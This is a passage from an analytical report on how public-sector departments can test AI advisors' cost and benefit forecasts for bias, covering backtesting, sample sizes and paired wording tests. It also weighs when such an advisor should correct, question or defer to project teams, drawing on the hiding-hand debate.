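Cho and Koshiyama call a positive score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. They therefore describe 14 models as optimistic and two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as pessimistic.

The score can't support these labels, because it stays the same if the two answers are swapped. Suppose one model gives the bypass an 80% chance of staying within budget and a 40% chance of exceeding it, and another gives 40% and 80%. Their forecasts are opposite, but both models score +20 and count as optimistic. A high score shows that a model's two answers are inconsistent, perhaps because it tends to give a high number for whatever outcome the question mentions.

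The study's own results show the problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing the exam and a 20% chance of failing. The score is −8, so this counts as pessimistic, although the model rated a pass more than three times as likely as a failure. The averages for six models are just as odd:

| Model | Average P(success) | Average P(failure) | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
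| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | Optimistic |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | Optimistic |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | Optimistic |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | Optimistic |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | Optimistic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | Pessimistic |

Three of the five models labeled optimists rated failure as more likely than success. The gap between the two probabilities was wider for Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku than for Claude Sonnet, the model labeled a pessimist. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that GPT-5.4-mini's score comes from "joint inflation" of both answers, but they keep its label. Even the gap would not reveal a bias, because the scenarios are invented and nobody knows how often such a shop would succeed.

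In the same study, every model repeated the true rate exactly when a scenario stated it, such as a 25% acceptance rate for a university course. This is encouraging for an advisor that is given the recorded overrun from past projects. But these scenarios gave the models little reason to depart from the stated rate, whereas a business case may contain 80 pages of argument that its road is different from past ones.

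Adding one sentence of good news, such as customers renewing their contracts with a new company, raised estimates by 13 to 15 points, and adding one of bad news lowered them by 7 to 10. The difference between the good and bad versions was 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet. Part of this shift is reasonable, because a renewed contract is evidence of success, but the study can't show how much is excessive. Still, a project's sponsor chooses nearly every sentence in a business case, so an advisor this sensitive to individual sentences needs checking.

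In an English-language test of five models, 28% to 33% of estimates moved the wrong way as evidence built up in one direction. An advisor with this fault might raise its cost forecast after reading that a ground survey had found solid rock where the team had feared a bog.

GPT-5.4's average estimate fell by only 3.6 points, from about 50 to 46, when its instructions included a warning that AI systems are often optimistic and a request to correct for this. Nobody knows the right answer, so it is unclear whether the lower figure was better. Such a warning is like an uplift of unknown size that isn't based on data from past projects.

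### Estimates compared with known results

To find the direction of a bias, a researcher needs to know the actual outcome. In *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the researchers recorded the resources that AI agents used to carry out tasks. They then replayed each run and, at every step, asked the same model how much more of those resources it would need to finish. The model could give a range or answer that the task was impossible.

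The four tasks were solving a box-pushing puzzle, searching for information, repairing software and managing a warehouse over 24 weeks. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the five models underestimated the remaining budget more often than they overestimated it.

Of the four, the warehouse is most like a public project, because the agent had to forecast costs in dollars as well as time and storage space. The best model's ranges contained the true figure 50% of the time, and the worst model's only 17%. Simply assuming that spending would continue at its current rate often predicted costs as well as the models did. That assumption is a useful baseline for an advisor that monitors a project under construction.

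The agents were also slow to predict their own failures. In runs that eventually failed, the models still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Models that were better at the tasks were only slightly better at judging whether they would finish, with a correlation of about 0.35, so a department can't assume that the most capable model will give the best estimates.

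These agents were forecasting their own work, and in a similar experiment two models erred in the opposite direction. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that GPT-5's estimates of how long it would take to do a short task were typically about six times too long, and GPT-4o's nearly four times. Both models often gave the minutes a person might need for work they finished in seconds. Two smaller models tended to estimate too little time. One, OLMo3-7B, overestimated easy tasks by 79% but put very hard ones at only 39% of their true length. If an advisor erred like OLMo3-7B when appraising roads, a test on minor junctions would make it look cautious even though it underestimated bypasses. The test projects should therefore vary in size and difficulty.

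*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured something different, namely how far models overrate their own answers. Five models answered new reasoning questions and estimated their chance of being right. They overestimated it by between 20% and 60%. People answering similar questions were right 66% of the time and expected to be right 70% of the time. (Seeing an AI's answer made people more accurate but also more overconfident.)

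Overconfidence differs from optimism, since a model can be far too sure that a road will be expensive. Overconfidence matters mainly for the range around an estimate. If an advisor's P80 figures cover the cost of only 60% of projects, a minister who asked for 80% certainty has received only 60%. The problem may be worst where help is most needed, because the models' overconfidence generally grew as they became less sure of their answers.

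Forecasts of benefits often depend on how people will behave, such as how many drivers will use a bypass or how many patients will book online. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes how models tend to overestimate how much interventions change behaviour. Some researchers therefore propose using models to rank interventions rather than estimate the size of their effects. But *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found that the errors varied widely between interventions and that some estimates were in the wrong direction. A flat reduction to an advisor's benefit forecasts would not correct such errors.

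An AI's mistakes may also resemble those of the people it is checking. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared language models' forecasting errors with those people made on the forecasting site Metaculus before ChatGPT existed. The error patterns had a correlation of 0.87, which the paper attributes to models learning human biases from their training text. If the same is true of construction costs, an advisor that agrees with the bypass team's £100 million estimate adds little independent support.

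### How a user's message affects the answer

Officials will often tell an AI advisor something about a project before asking for its advice. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested whether earlier messages affect a model's decisions. They gave eight models the same decisions with no earlier message, with a neutral message from a user, and with a message that showed one of nine common biases. The neutral message let them separate the effect of a biased message from the effect of having any earlier message.

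Of the nine biases measured in the models' answers, only the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to underestimate a plan's time, cost and risks, increased in all eight models after biased messages. Messages showing any of the nine biases tended to have this effect, not just messages that were optimistic about a plan. Even a neutral message raised the average score across all nine biases in seven of the eight models.

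The average changes were small, at most about 0.1 on a scale that runs to 1. The study tested older models, such as GPT-4o, which chose between set answers to invented problems, so it is weak evidence about how much a bypass manager's enthusiasm would change a cost forecast. But its three conditions are worth copying, because a test without conversation may miss a bias that appears in normal use.

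### Harsh and lenient reviewers

Most of the evidence on how harshly AI systems review documents comes from reviews of scientific papers. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), models gave higher ratings than human reviewers did. Phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by Meta's Llama, 16 of 50 by a GPT model and 44 of 192 by people.

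*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave lower ratings than human reviewers did to the best papers, those a conference had chosen for talks. None of the three models tested reproduced the human reviewers' distinction between these papers and those chosen only for posters. The models also used a narrower range of the rating scale.

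In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), models' forecasts were mostly more cautious than prediction markets, and some models tended to avoid very high or very low probabilities. This caution differs from pessimism because an advisor that keeps its answers near the middle will underrate an excellent project and overrate a hopeless one. Its average error across all projects could still be zero.

A tester can look for this pattern by grouping projects by the advisor's forecast and checking the average error in each group. Grouping them by the actual result would be misleading. Even an ideal forecaster will underestimate the cost of the projects that turned out worst, because bad luck helped put them in that group.

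### AI projects and AI-written business cases

Many business cases now propose to buy AI, and models may judge these proposals too favourably. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models to estimate the salaries of 2,004 real jobs. Half involved AI, and they matched these with non-AI jobs that had the same occupation, state, industry and pay level. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% on average for the AI jobs and by 3.5% for the others.

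The researchers then changed only the job title. An AI title raised the estimated salary by about 10%. In the matched pairs, the real AI jobs paid only 2.7% more, so the models exaggerated a real difference. In a further experiment with university courses, the models overestimated the number of qualifications awarded by AI programmes by about 28% more than they did for other computing programmes. All 11 models showed the bias in both experiments.

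The method suits business cases well, even though salaries and qualifications are not project benefits. It measures signed errors against real records and tests the effect of changing a single detail. A department could add or remove the words "AI-powered" in the title of a proposal for a new case-handling system, keep the technical description, costs and expected workload the same, and check that the advisor's estimate does not change.

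Models also tend to favour text written by models. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed an experiment in which five models chose between human and AI descriptions of the same product. Each model chose GPT-4's description over the human one between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges chose it 36% of the time. He did not detect a tendency for models to favour their own writing over that of other models. The preference would therefore remain if one company's AI drafted a business case and another's reviewed it.

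In *LLM-REVal* (2025), an AI rewrote human-authored scientific papers paragraph by paragraph without changing their content. AI reviewers scored the papers higher as the style became more like AI writing. A project team might similarly get a more favourable review by having an AI polish its prose, even if its £100 million cost estimate stayed the same. Nobody has shown that this would also change the reviewing AI's own estimate of the cost.

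The name on a document can affect how an AI rates it. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), an Anthropic model gave a text higher marks when the label attributed it to a rival company's AI, while a Google model gave it lower marks. Text scored higher when the label named a person than when it named an AI. Removing authors' names from a business case before an AI reviews it takes almost no effort and also prevents the advisor from reacting to a consultancy's reputation.

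### The £6.3 billion savings estimate

The British government already uses a language model to produce benefit figures. In its framework for digital business cases, the Government Digital Service estimates that AI could save the civil service £6.3 billion a year, with £1.1 billion from lower costs and £5.2 billion from higher productivity. The service used a model to identify more than 1.5 million tasks in 200,000 job descriptions and score how far current AI tools could automate or assist with each one. It has published the method as a ready-made tool that departments can use to work out their own figures.

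The score measures whether AI could help with a task, not whether staff will use the tool, how long they will spend checking its work, or what they will do with the time they save. An analyst needs assumptions about all three to estimate a benefit from the score, and the result depends heavily on them. In the framework's example of a sensitivity test, raising the assumed reduction in task time from 15% to 30% doubles the benefit.

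One of the published numbers is also hard to believe. The framework equates the £5.2 billion with 5.2 million working hours, which would make each hour worth £1,000. If the hours were weekly rather than annual, each would be worth about £19, which is plausible, but the framework does not say that they are weekly. An AI advisor could find the discrepancy with one division, and should do so before anyone copies the figure into a business case.

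The £1.1 billion is 5.3% of the salary bill used in the analysis, so the bill is about £21 billion and the £5.2 billion is about a quarter of it. In a government trial of Microsoft's Copilot, 20,000 civil servants saved an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6% of a 7.4-hour working day. That would be worth about £1.2 billion on the same salary bill. Specialised tools may save more than the general-purpose one in the trial, but a business case that claims £5.2 billion should explain where the other £4 billion or so will come from.

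The department could test the model's scores by having staff do, say, 200 randomly chosen tasks with and without the AI tool, then comparing the time saved on each with the model's prediction. That would take months rather than years. Asking another language model to check the scores would provide much weaker evidence, especially as Trabelsi and colleagues found the same pro-AI bias in every model they tested.

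### Backtesting on projects the AI cannot remember

The best test of an advisor's estimates is a backtest on completed projects, covering benefits as well as costs. This is difficult with language models because their training data may include the outcomes. If the data included a newspaper report that a road cost £130 million, the advisor could "forecast" that figure without any forecasting skill. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), telling models to ignore later information fails because they can't reliably identify which of their knowledge dates from before the decision. Internet searches can also return later information, even with a date filter.

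The tester should therefore choose projects whose results became available only after the model's training data ended. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) points out that some models have given specific information about events after their stated cut-off dates, so it is safer to leave a gap of several months. Even then, the training data may include reports of trouble during construction. For example, local news may have covered a road's rising cost for years before its final accounts appeared.

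Unpublished records are a good alternative. A department may have hundreds of files on small schemes that finished years ago and attracted no press coverage. The age of a project doesn't matter as long as neither its final cost nor any account of the work was ever made public. The department must also make sure that the AI's supplier does not keep the files for training.

Before the backtest, the tester can give the model only each project's name, ask for its final cost, and drop any project the model gets nearly right. Asking for the cost is better than asking whether the model knows it. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) introduces a benchmark that compares what models claim to know about dated financial facts with what they can recall, because backtest safeguards may rely on such claims.

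A tester who has both older and newer projects can also compare the advisor's errors on the two groups. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) uses this approach, separating questions settled before the training cut-off from those settled after it. Suppose the advisor misses by an average of 12 points for roads completed before the cut-off and 30 points for later ones. It may have memorized the earlier results, or the later roads may have been harder to forecast because inflation jumped. If the project teams' own forecasts were equally accurate in both periods, memorization is the more likely explanation.

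The choice of projects can bias the test in other ways. A sample limited to roads finished by a certain date, like Park's, leaves out the slow ones. A better test takes every project approved in a given period, allows enough time for most to finish, and records which ones the government cancelled or has yet to complete. Because projects with low estimates are more likely to be approved, an advisor that relies on the submitted figure will also look more optimistic in the test than it would across all applications.

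### Keeping cost and benefit errors apart

For each project, the tester records the signed error. The tester can express the cost error in percentage points of the original estimate. If the advisor forecasts a 15% cost overrun for a road and the actual overrun is 25%, the error is −10 points.

Optimism makes cost errors negative and benefit errors positive, so the two should always be averaged separately. Suppose the advisor forecasts that a road will cost £110 million and bring benefits of £180 million, but it actually costs £120 million and brings benefits of £170 million. The errors (forecast minus actual) are −£10 million and +£10 million, which average to zero even though the advisor was too optimistic about both.

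The tester should calculate the same errors for the project team's estimate and for a simple uplift based on past projects. If the advisor's estimates are 10 points too low on average and the teams' are 25 points too low, the advisor's are an improvement. But if the simple uplift has no bias and its errors on individual projects are no larger than the advisor's, the department doesn't need a language model to produce the estimate.

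The test should also cover the advisor's ranges. If costs stay within its P80 figures on only 55 of 100 projects, the ranges are too narrow or too low, and the signed errors will help show which.

### How many projects a test needs

Project costs vary so much that a small test can't reveal a moderate bias. The usual formula for the number of projects needed is:

**number of projects = (2.8 × standard deviation ÷ bias)²**

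If an advisor's errors vary as much as the overruns in Park's study, with a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points, detecting a bias of 10 points takes (2.8 × 40 ÷ 10)², or about 125 projects. The 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting the bias if it exists and a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't.

| Average bias to detect | Projects needed if errors have a standard deviation of 30 points | Projects needed if it is 40 points |
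|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 282 | 502 |
| 10 points | 71 | 125 |
| 15 points | 31 | 56 |
| 20 points | 18 | 31 |

A department with 20 finished roads could reliably detect a bias of about 25 points, but not one of 10. If its test finds no significant bias, it should report the uncertainty and not declare the advisor unbiased. For example, if the average error across the 20 roads is −5 points, the true bias could plausibly be anywhere from about −23 to +13. The formula also assumes that no single project dominates the average, and a few very large overruns can make even 125 projects too few.

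Running the advisor many times on the same projects does not solve this. If it makes 50 forecasts for each of 20 roads, there are 1,000 forecasts but still only 20 final costs. The larger number can mislead. When Żatuchin treated each of the 21,828 choices in his data as separate evidence, the models seemed to have a highly significant preference for their own writing. This apparent preference disappeared when he allowed for the variation between pairs of models. Repeated runs are still useful because averaging them removes some of the random variation in the advisor's answers.

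Comparing the advisor's forecasts with the team's takes fewer projects than measuring the advisor's bias alone, because the same bad weather and inflation affect both forecasts' errors for a given road. If the difference between their errors has a standard deviation of 20 points, about 31 projects are enough to detect an average difference of 10 points.

Tests of benefit forecasts will be much weaker because so few projects have benefit data. If benefit errors vary as much as cost errors, a test using the ten English local transport schemes with value-for-money results could reliably detect only a bias of about 35 points or more.

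### Changing the story but not the facts

Some tests don't require final costs. The tester prepares two versions of a business case that should lead to the same estimate, and any difference between the advisor's answers is an error. This avoids the weakness in Cho and Koshiyama's narrative test, where the added sentence contained new information.

In one version, the bypass might be "a transformative investment with overwhelming local support". In the other, it is "a 10-kilometre road", with the same costs, ground survey and timetable. Local support may well be real, but it does not make asphalt cheaper. Several other changes are worth testing in the same way:

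| What the tester changes | What the advisor's answer should do |
|---|---|
| Enthusiastic or plain wording | Stay the same |
| Original text or text polished by an AI | Stay the same |
| "AI-powered" added to the project's title | Stay the same |
| No message, a neutral message, or a message saying the minister has announced £100 million | Stay the same |
| Northern route first or southern route first | Stay the same |
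| Chance of staying within budget or chance of exceeding it | Add up to 100% |
| Ground survey showing solid rock or deep peat | Forecast a higher cost for peat |

The order of the options is worth testing because, in the runs where Żatuchin could check, the order of the two descriptions typically decided about 40% of the choices. The question about exceeding the budget uses the *OptimismBench* score to check consistency, which is what the score can measure. The ground survey is included to catch an advisor that passes the other tests by giving the same answer to everything.

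About 30 business cases are enough to detect an average shift of 5 points if the shifts have a standard deviation of 10. A department can therefore run these paired tests within days of getting a new system. The tests show whether irrelevant details influence the advisor, but not whether its estimates are right. An advisor could ignore those details and still give estimates that are 20% too low for every road, so the paired tests do not replace the backtest.

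### Testing again when the model changes

Suppliers regularly replace the model behind an AI product, and the new one may behave differently. Cho and Koshiyama compared models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants. This training raised the sum of the success and failure probabilities by 15 to 41 points in four Llama models and lowered it by 6 to 16 points in five of Alibaba's Qwen models. Further training can therefore greatly change how a model answers questions about probability, although these figures don't measure optimism.

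A department should record the exact model version, instructions and document collection it tested, and repeat the tests when any of them changes. Running the old and new versions on the same projects will reveal a change sooner than testing each on different ones. If an earlier test led the department to add 10 points to the advisor's cost forecasts, it should check whether the new model still needs that adjustment before applying it. The new model may no longer have the bias, in which case the adjustment would make its forecasts too pessimistic.

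A new model also usually has a later training cut-off. A road whose final cost was published in early 2026 may be a fair test for a model trained on data up to 2025, but its successor's training data may include that cost. The department therefore needs a steady supply of newly completed projects, or a private archive that no developer can use. It should also keep some projects out of routine testing. If staff adjust the instructions until the advisor does well on the same 125 roads, good results on those roads become weak evidence of how it will do on the next one.

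### When the results take ten years

If a government approves the bypass in 2027, the road might open in 2032 and have its five-year evaluation in 2037. By then the department will have replaced the advisor many times. It can still learn from the 2027 forecast if, before anyone acts on that forecast, it saves the business case as submitted, the model version and instructions, the cost and benefit forecasts with their ranges, and the project team's own figures.

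Some results arrive much earlier than the final evaluation:

| Year | Result | Forecast it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Contract price | Early growth in cost |
| 2029 | Completion of groundworks | Duration |
| 2032 | Opening and provisional final cost | Total cost and duration |
| 2033 | First-year traffic | Demand |
| 2037 | Five-year evaluation | Benefits |

The contract price is a useful early check because, as Mott MacDonald's figures suggest, a good deal of cost growth can happen before construction. A price far from the advisor's forecast can show early that the forecast was wrong, but a price that matches it does not prove it right, since a contractor may bid low and recover the money through later claims.

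In the meantime, a department might test the advisor on shorter projects, such as junction repairs or software upgrades that finish within a year. It should be careful about applying the results to large roads, because skill at estimating one kind of project may not carry over to another. When Lin and colleagues trained models to estimate the budget for one kind of task and tested them on another, the models kept only 17% to 36% of their score.

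The advisor's forecast can also change the result it predicts. If the advisor forecasts that a road will cost £125 million and the team responds by removing a bridge, the final cost may be £105 million. The forecast would then look £20 million too high, although it might have been right for the original design. The department should record such changes and, where possible, estimate what the removed work would have cost.

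The department can avoid the problem by running the advisor silently before introducing it. Officials appraise projects as usual, and the advisor's forecasts stay sealed until the results are in. This gives a clean comparison, but officials cannot act on a correct warning. A sensible compromise is to limit silent running to a fixed trial period, or to smaller projects where a missed warning would do less harm.

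A single department that completes 12 suitable projects a year would need more than ten years to collect 125, which may still be too long to wait. Departments and local authorities could shorten the wait by pooling their results, provided that they measure overruns from the same stage and treat contingency in the same way. Publishing the pooled results would also let outsiders check the advisor. But future models can be trained on published results, so the department should run each new project's backtest before it releases the final cost.

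## Deciding when the AI should correct, question or defer

A department learns from a backtest how far its AI advisor's forecasts miss and in which direction. It must still decide what the advisor may do when an estimate looks wrong. In the bypass example, the project team maintains its estimate of £100 million, while the AI forecasts £125 million. The AI could apply the official uplift, propose its own figure, ask the team to justify its estimate, or leave the decision to the official accountable for the project.

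### Four positions

The simplest policy is to have the AI add the official uplift to every estimate and do nothing else. Its big advantage is that nobody can talk the AI out of it. Edinburgh's tram planners could not have argued their uplift away if a program had simply multiplied the base estimate. The policy would also treat every team alike and keep the AI's own bias out of the figures. But the correction is only as accurate as the percentage it uses. It would have made many Icelandic road estimates worse, and it would wrongly cut the benefits of government software by 54%.

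An AI that proposes its own correction can use much more information than the official uplift, which depends on little more than a road's category and stage. It can read the ground survey, the contract and the timetable and compare them with records of finished roads. If it has a good record in backtests, ignoring its forecast wastes money. But any bias it has will affect every project in the department.

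Some officials will prefer an AI that only asks questions, as Assure Assist does for reviewers of major projects. The team loses an hour if a question is mistaken, whereas a mistaken correction could stop a town from getting its road. Questions also suit problems that a percentage adjustment can't fix, such as a junction that the council has yet to decide on. However, a question doesn't show how large the possible error is. If the team replies that its groundworks figure is sound, the approver still has only the £100 million estimate and can't tell whether the doubt was about £1 million or £40 million.

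The argument for deferring to the accountable official is mainly about responsibility. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, hold that a named person must answer for each decision a model contributes to, and cannot pass that responsibility to the model. The official may also know things that no document records. These are good reasons for a person to make the decision, but they don't require the AI to keep quiet about the cost. To justify that silence, one would have to believe that low estimates sometimes do good.

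### The hiding hand

In 1967 the economist Albert Hirschman argued that planners underestimate both the difficulty of a project and their own ability to solve problems. If they foresaw only the difficulties, they would never begin. Because they miss both, they start projects and then find ways to rescue them. He called this the *hiding hand*. If he was right, an AI that corrects a low cost estimate may stop a project that would have turned out well.

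In *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, Flyvbjerg retells Hirschman's example of a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh. The planners counted on nearby bamboo forests for pulp, but soon after the mill opened, 85% of the bamboo flowered and died. The managers imported pulp, collected bamboo from other regions and looked for faster-growing species, and the mill stayed open. Politicians have found it convenient to believe, as Hirschman did, that underestimating a project's difficulties can be beneficial. Flyvbjerg quotes Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, who wrote that for civic projects "the first budget is really just a down payment".

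Hirschman's evidence was weak. He studied only 11 projects and admitted privately that he had wanted to emphasise unexpected successes. The paper mill later failed.

In *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015) tested Hirschman's hiding hand idea on 2,062 large projects. If the hiding hand were typical, benefits would usually exceed their forecasts by more than costs did. On average, costs were 39% above forecast and benefits were 10% below. Only 327 projects had data on both, and 22% of those fitted Hirschman's pattern. One was Denmark's Great Belt bridge, which cost 45% more than planned but brought 90% more benefit. Hirschman had also expected planners to learn from such experiences, but cost overruns showed no trend over time and benefit shortfalls grew slightly worse.

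A project with those average errors ends up with about 65% of its forecast benefit-cost ratio (BCR). The bypass, forecast at 1.8, would have a BCR of about 1.17. This shows a limit of Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's test, which counted a project against Hirschman if it did worse than forecast, even though such a project can still be worth building.

Hirschman's defenders made other objections. Lepenies (2018) thought a large statistical sample was the wrong way to judge a qualitative idea. Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, complained that the test ignored benefits over a project's whole life, and found that the hiding hand prevailed in 161 World Bank projects. Graham Room suggested that Flyvbjerg was imposing a quantitative framework on Hirschman. Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, replied that Hirschman had called the pattern typical, which is a claim about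 how often it occurs.

He replied to Ika that the 161 results came from supervisors' memories of their own projects, which they had rated on a seven-point scale with four points for success and three for failure. The lopsided scale can't explain much, because Ika found about four rescued projects for every one that failed on both counts, and random answers would have produced only four for every three. The supervisors' memories are a more serious problem, since people tend to remember their projects as better than they were.

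The evidence from dams supports Hirschman better. In *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects*, Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins estimated 40 years of benefits for 43 dams, 23 of which cost over 10% more than planned. Fourteen of those 23 were still worth more than they cost, by $11.3 billion in total, while the other nine lost $2.3 billion. One Colombian dam, Guavio, accounts for about three-quarters of the losses. An AI that had stopped all 23 would have prevented those losses but given up nearly five times as much in gains.

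However, most of the 14 successes did not depend on planners being ignorant of the true cost. Hirschman's explanation holds only if planners would have rejected the dam had they known that cost. In the study's figures, the true cost exceeded the forecast benefits at only four of the 14: Yantan in China, Sir in Turkey, Sigalda in Iceland and La Higuera in Chile. Those four produced $1.8 billion of the $11.3 billion. Planners would have approved the other ten even with an accurate cost estimate. With accurate forecasts of both costs and benefits, they would have approved all 14 and rejected the nine that lost money.

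The hiding hand is therefore a good reason to correct benefits as well as costs, rather than to leave a low cost estimate alone. That includes raising a benefit forecast when the records show that it is too low. An AI that corrected only the costs would have stopped Yantan, which turned out to be worth $1.2 billion more than it cost.

### A rule for accuracy

Whether the AI's forecast is better than the team's is a question that a department can answer from past projects. For each forecaster, it needs the *bias*, which is the average signed error, and the *variance*, which is the square of the standard deviation of those errors (the spread). It then calculates:

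**score = bias² + variance**

The score is the average squared error, so lower is better, and one large miss counts for more than several small ones. Under the rule, the AI corrects the team when its score is lower than the team's.

Suppose, with all errors in percentage points of the original estimate, a department has these records:

| Forecaster | Bias | Spread | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic team | −30 | 35 | 900 + 1,225 = 2,125 |
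| AI advisor | +10 | 40 | 100 + 1,600 = 1,700 |
| Careful team | −10 | 35 | 100 + 1,225 = 1,325 |

The AI should correct the optimistic team and defer to the careful one. The AI's forecasts are more erratic than either team's, but the optimistic team's bias outweighs this. The AI should switch from deferring to correcting when a team's estimates are about 22 points too low.

A department needs many past projects to know which side of that line a team is on. With 20 projects and a measured bias of −30 points, the true bias could plausibly be anywhere from −14 to −46. Both forecasters should also have estimated the same projects, or the one with the easier set will look better.

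The rule compares two unadjusted forecasts, but a third is often better than both. If the department knows that the optimistic team's estimates run 30 points low, it can add 30 points. That removes the bias and leaves a score of 1,225, which is better than the AI's 1,700. Averaging the AI's forecast with the team's original one gives a bias of −10 points and, if their errors are unrelated, a score of about 806. In practice the errors will be correlated, because neither forecaster knows about the water main under the route. Even with a correlation of 0.5, the average scores about 1,156.

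A low score for the AI therefore shows that the team's figure needs correcting, but not that the AI's figure should replace it. The department should test the simple uplift and the average on the same projects before choosing.

### What the rule leaves out

A more accurate forecast can still lead to a worse decision. Take a road that the team prices at £100 million and the AI at £140 million, and that will really cost £130 million. These errors match the biases of the optimistic team and the AI. To keep the example simple, suppose that the government builds the road if its benefits exceed its costs:

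| Benefits | True gain or loss | Decision at £100 million | Decision at £140 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| £90 million | −£40 million | Reject | Reject |
| £120 million | −£10 million | Build | Reject |
| £135 million | +£5 million | Build | Reject |
| £180 million | +£50 million | Build | Build |

If the road's benefits are £120 million, the AI's correction saves the public £10 million. But if they are £135 million, the correction stops a road worth building, which the team's less accurate estimate would have approved. An AI that leans towards caution will keep making this mistake, and the department will struggle to detect it because a rejected road has no final cost to check the estimate against.

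The loss from a wrong rejection depends on where the money goes. If the government spends it on another road that is worth £4 million more than its cost, turning down the first one loses £1 million, not £5 million. Similarly, rejecting all 23 dams would have cost much less than the figures suggest if the World Bank had had other good projects waiting.

In the first and last rows of the table, the correction doesn't change whether the project is approved. It may still affect the budget, since a department that builds the road with £180 million of benefits will need £130 million to pay for it. Before challenging a figure, the AI should work out whether the correction could change the approval, the choice between options or the budget. If it could change none of these, a short note is enough.

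A correction that applies to one option deserves more attention than one that applies to all of them. Suppose the bypass's northern route costs £100 million and has a BCR of 1.8, while the southern route costs £110 million and has a BCR of 1.6. Adding 25% to both costs leaves the northern route ahead. But if the AI finds deep peat under the northern route alone, raising its cost to £125 million, that route's BCR falls to 1.44 and the southern route looks better.

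### Applying the rule to estimates

The case for correcting a forecast is clearest when there is good reference data for it. The Department for Transport has such data for British roads, where the average overrun is 20%. Adding 20% to the bypass's base estimate of £92 million, which excludes its £8 million of contingency, gives about £110 million. The AI should show this figure next to the team's £100 million and use it as the starting point, so that the team has to justify a lower one. The AI's own forecast of £125 million should replace the £110 million only if its past forecasts have been more accurate than the simple uplift.

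When the data are thin, the AI should ask questions instead. Suppose a department wants its first automated system for handling benefit claims, and the AI can find only five projects that are at all similar. An average of five overruns is uncertain, and with a spread of 40 points this adds 40² ÷ 5, or 320, to the AI's score of 1,700. If the five are so loosely comparable that their true average could easily be 15 points out, that adds another 15², or 225. The total is 2,245, worse than even the optimistic team's 2,125.

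The official generic uplift still applies to the claims system, since HM Treasury requires an adjustment from organisations with no evidence of their own. The AI can also show the five overruns as a range, ask how the team priced the work of moving old records, and calculate how far costs could rise before the system stopped being worthwhile. It could also suggest a £500,000 trial, which may reveal more than any correction based on five projects. The Treasury recommends research and pilot studies to reduce this kind of uncertainty.

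A team may have evidence that its project is different, such as a new ground survey for the bypass. The AI should first check whether the finished roads had surveys too. If they did, the survey does not set this road apart, because those roads overran anyway. If most of them had none, and bad ground caused a quarter of their overruns, a thorough survey that found firm ground would justify removing up to a quarter of the £18 million uplift. Removing the full quarter would lower the forecast from about £110 million to £106 million.

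Someone outside the team must be able to verify the evidence. A signed quotation qualifies, and an AI is well suited to checking it for exclusions, which matter because a firm price that leaves out drainage is no evidence of what drainage will cost. A claim that the team is unusually experienced needs support from its past projects. When the evidence is sound, the AI should accept it, even if its own initial forecast was higher.

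If the team has already applied an official uplift, the AI should check the category, the base and the arithmetic, and then leave the figure alone. Suppose the department's scale gives £103 million, but the records of British roads point to £110 million. The bypass team has no power to settle a disagreement with the official scale, so the AI should keep the £103 million and report the £7 million gap to the approver and to the officials who maintain the scale.

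### Objectives, fairness and benefits without a price

The accuracy rule applies only where a forecast can be compared with an outcome. A decision to favour a poor town over a rich one, for example, has no signed error. HM Treasury states that the Green Book does not set objectives or make policy decisions. The Treasury leaves decision-makers to balance a project's priced benefits against its unpriced ones, its risks and its effects on different groups. A project with a BCR below 1 can still be good value for money if its unpriced benefits are large enough. An AI advisor should defer to decision-makers on all of these judgements.

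One experiment shows what could happen if it didn't. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked four models to divide a national social budget between 12 areas of spending. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 each did this six times for Spain and six times for Germany. The models' budgets looked very different from what European governments spend. The last column of this table gives the result of splitting the money equally among the 72 smaller categories on the form:

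| Area | Models' average share | Approximate actual share | Equal split of the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 15% | 40–45% | 7% |
| Health | 19% | 28% | 15% |
| Employment | 11% | 5–6% | 10% |
| Housing | 9% | 2% | 10% |

Actual spending records what governments do, not what they ought to do, so the gap doesn't prove the models wrong. The gap may not reflect anything like values either. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán think the models favoured subjects prominent in public debate, such as housing. But the models' shares for housing and employment are close to an equal split, so the layout of the form could explain much of the pattern. The instructions also mentioned housing shortages in both countries.

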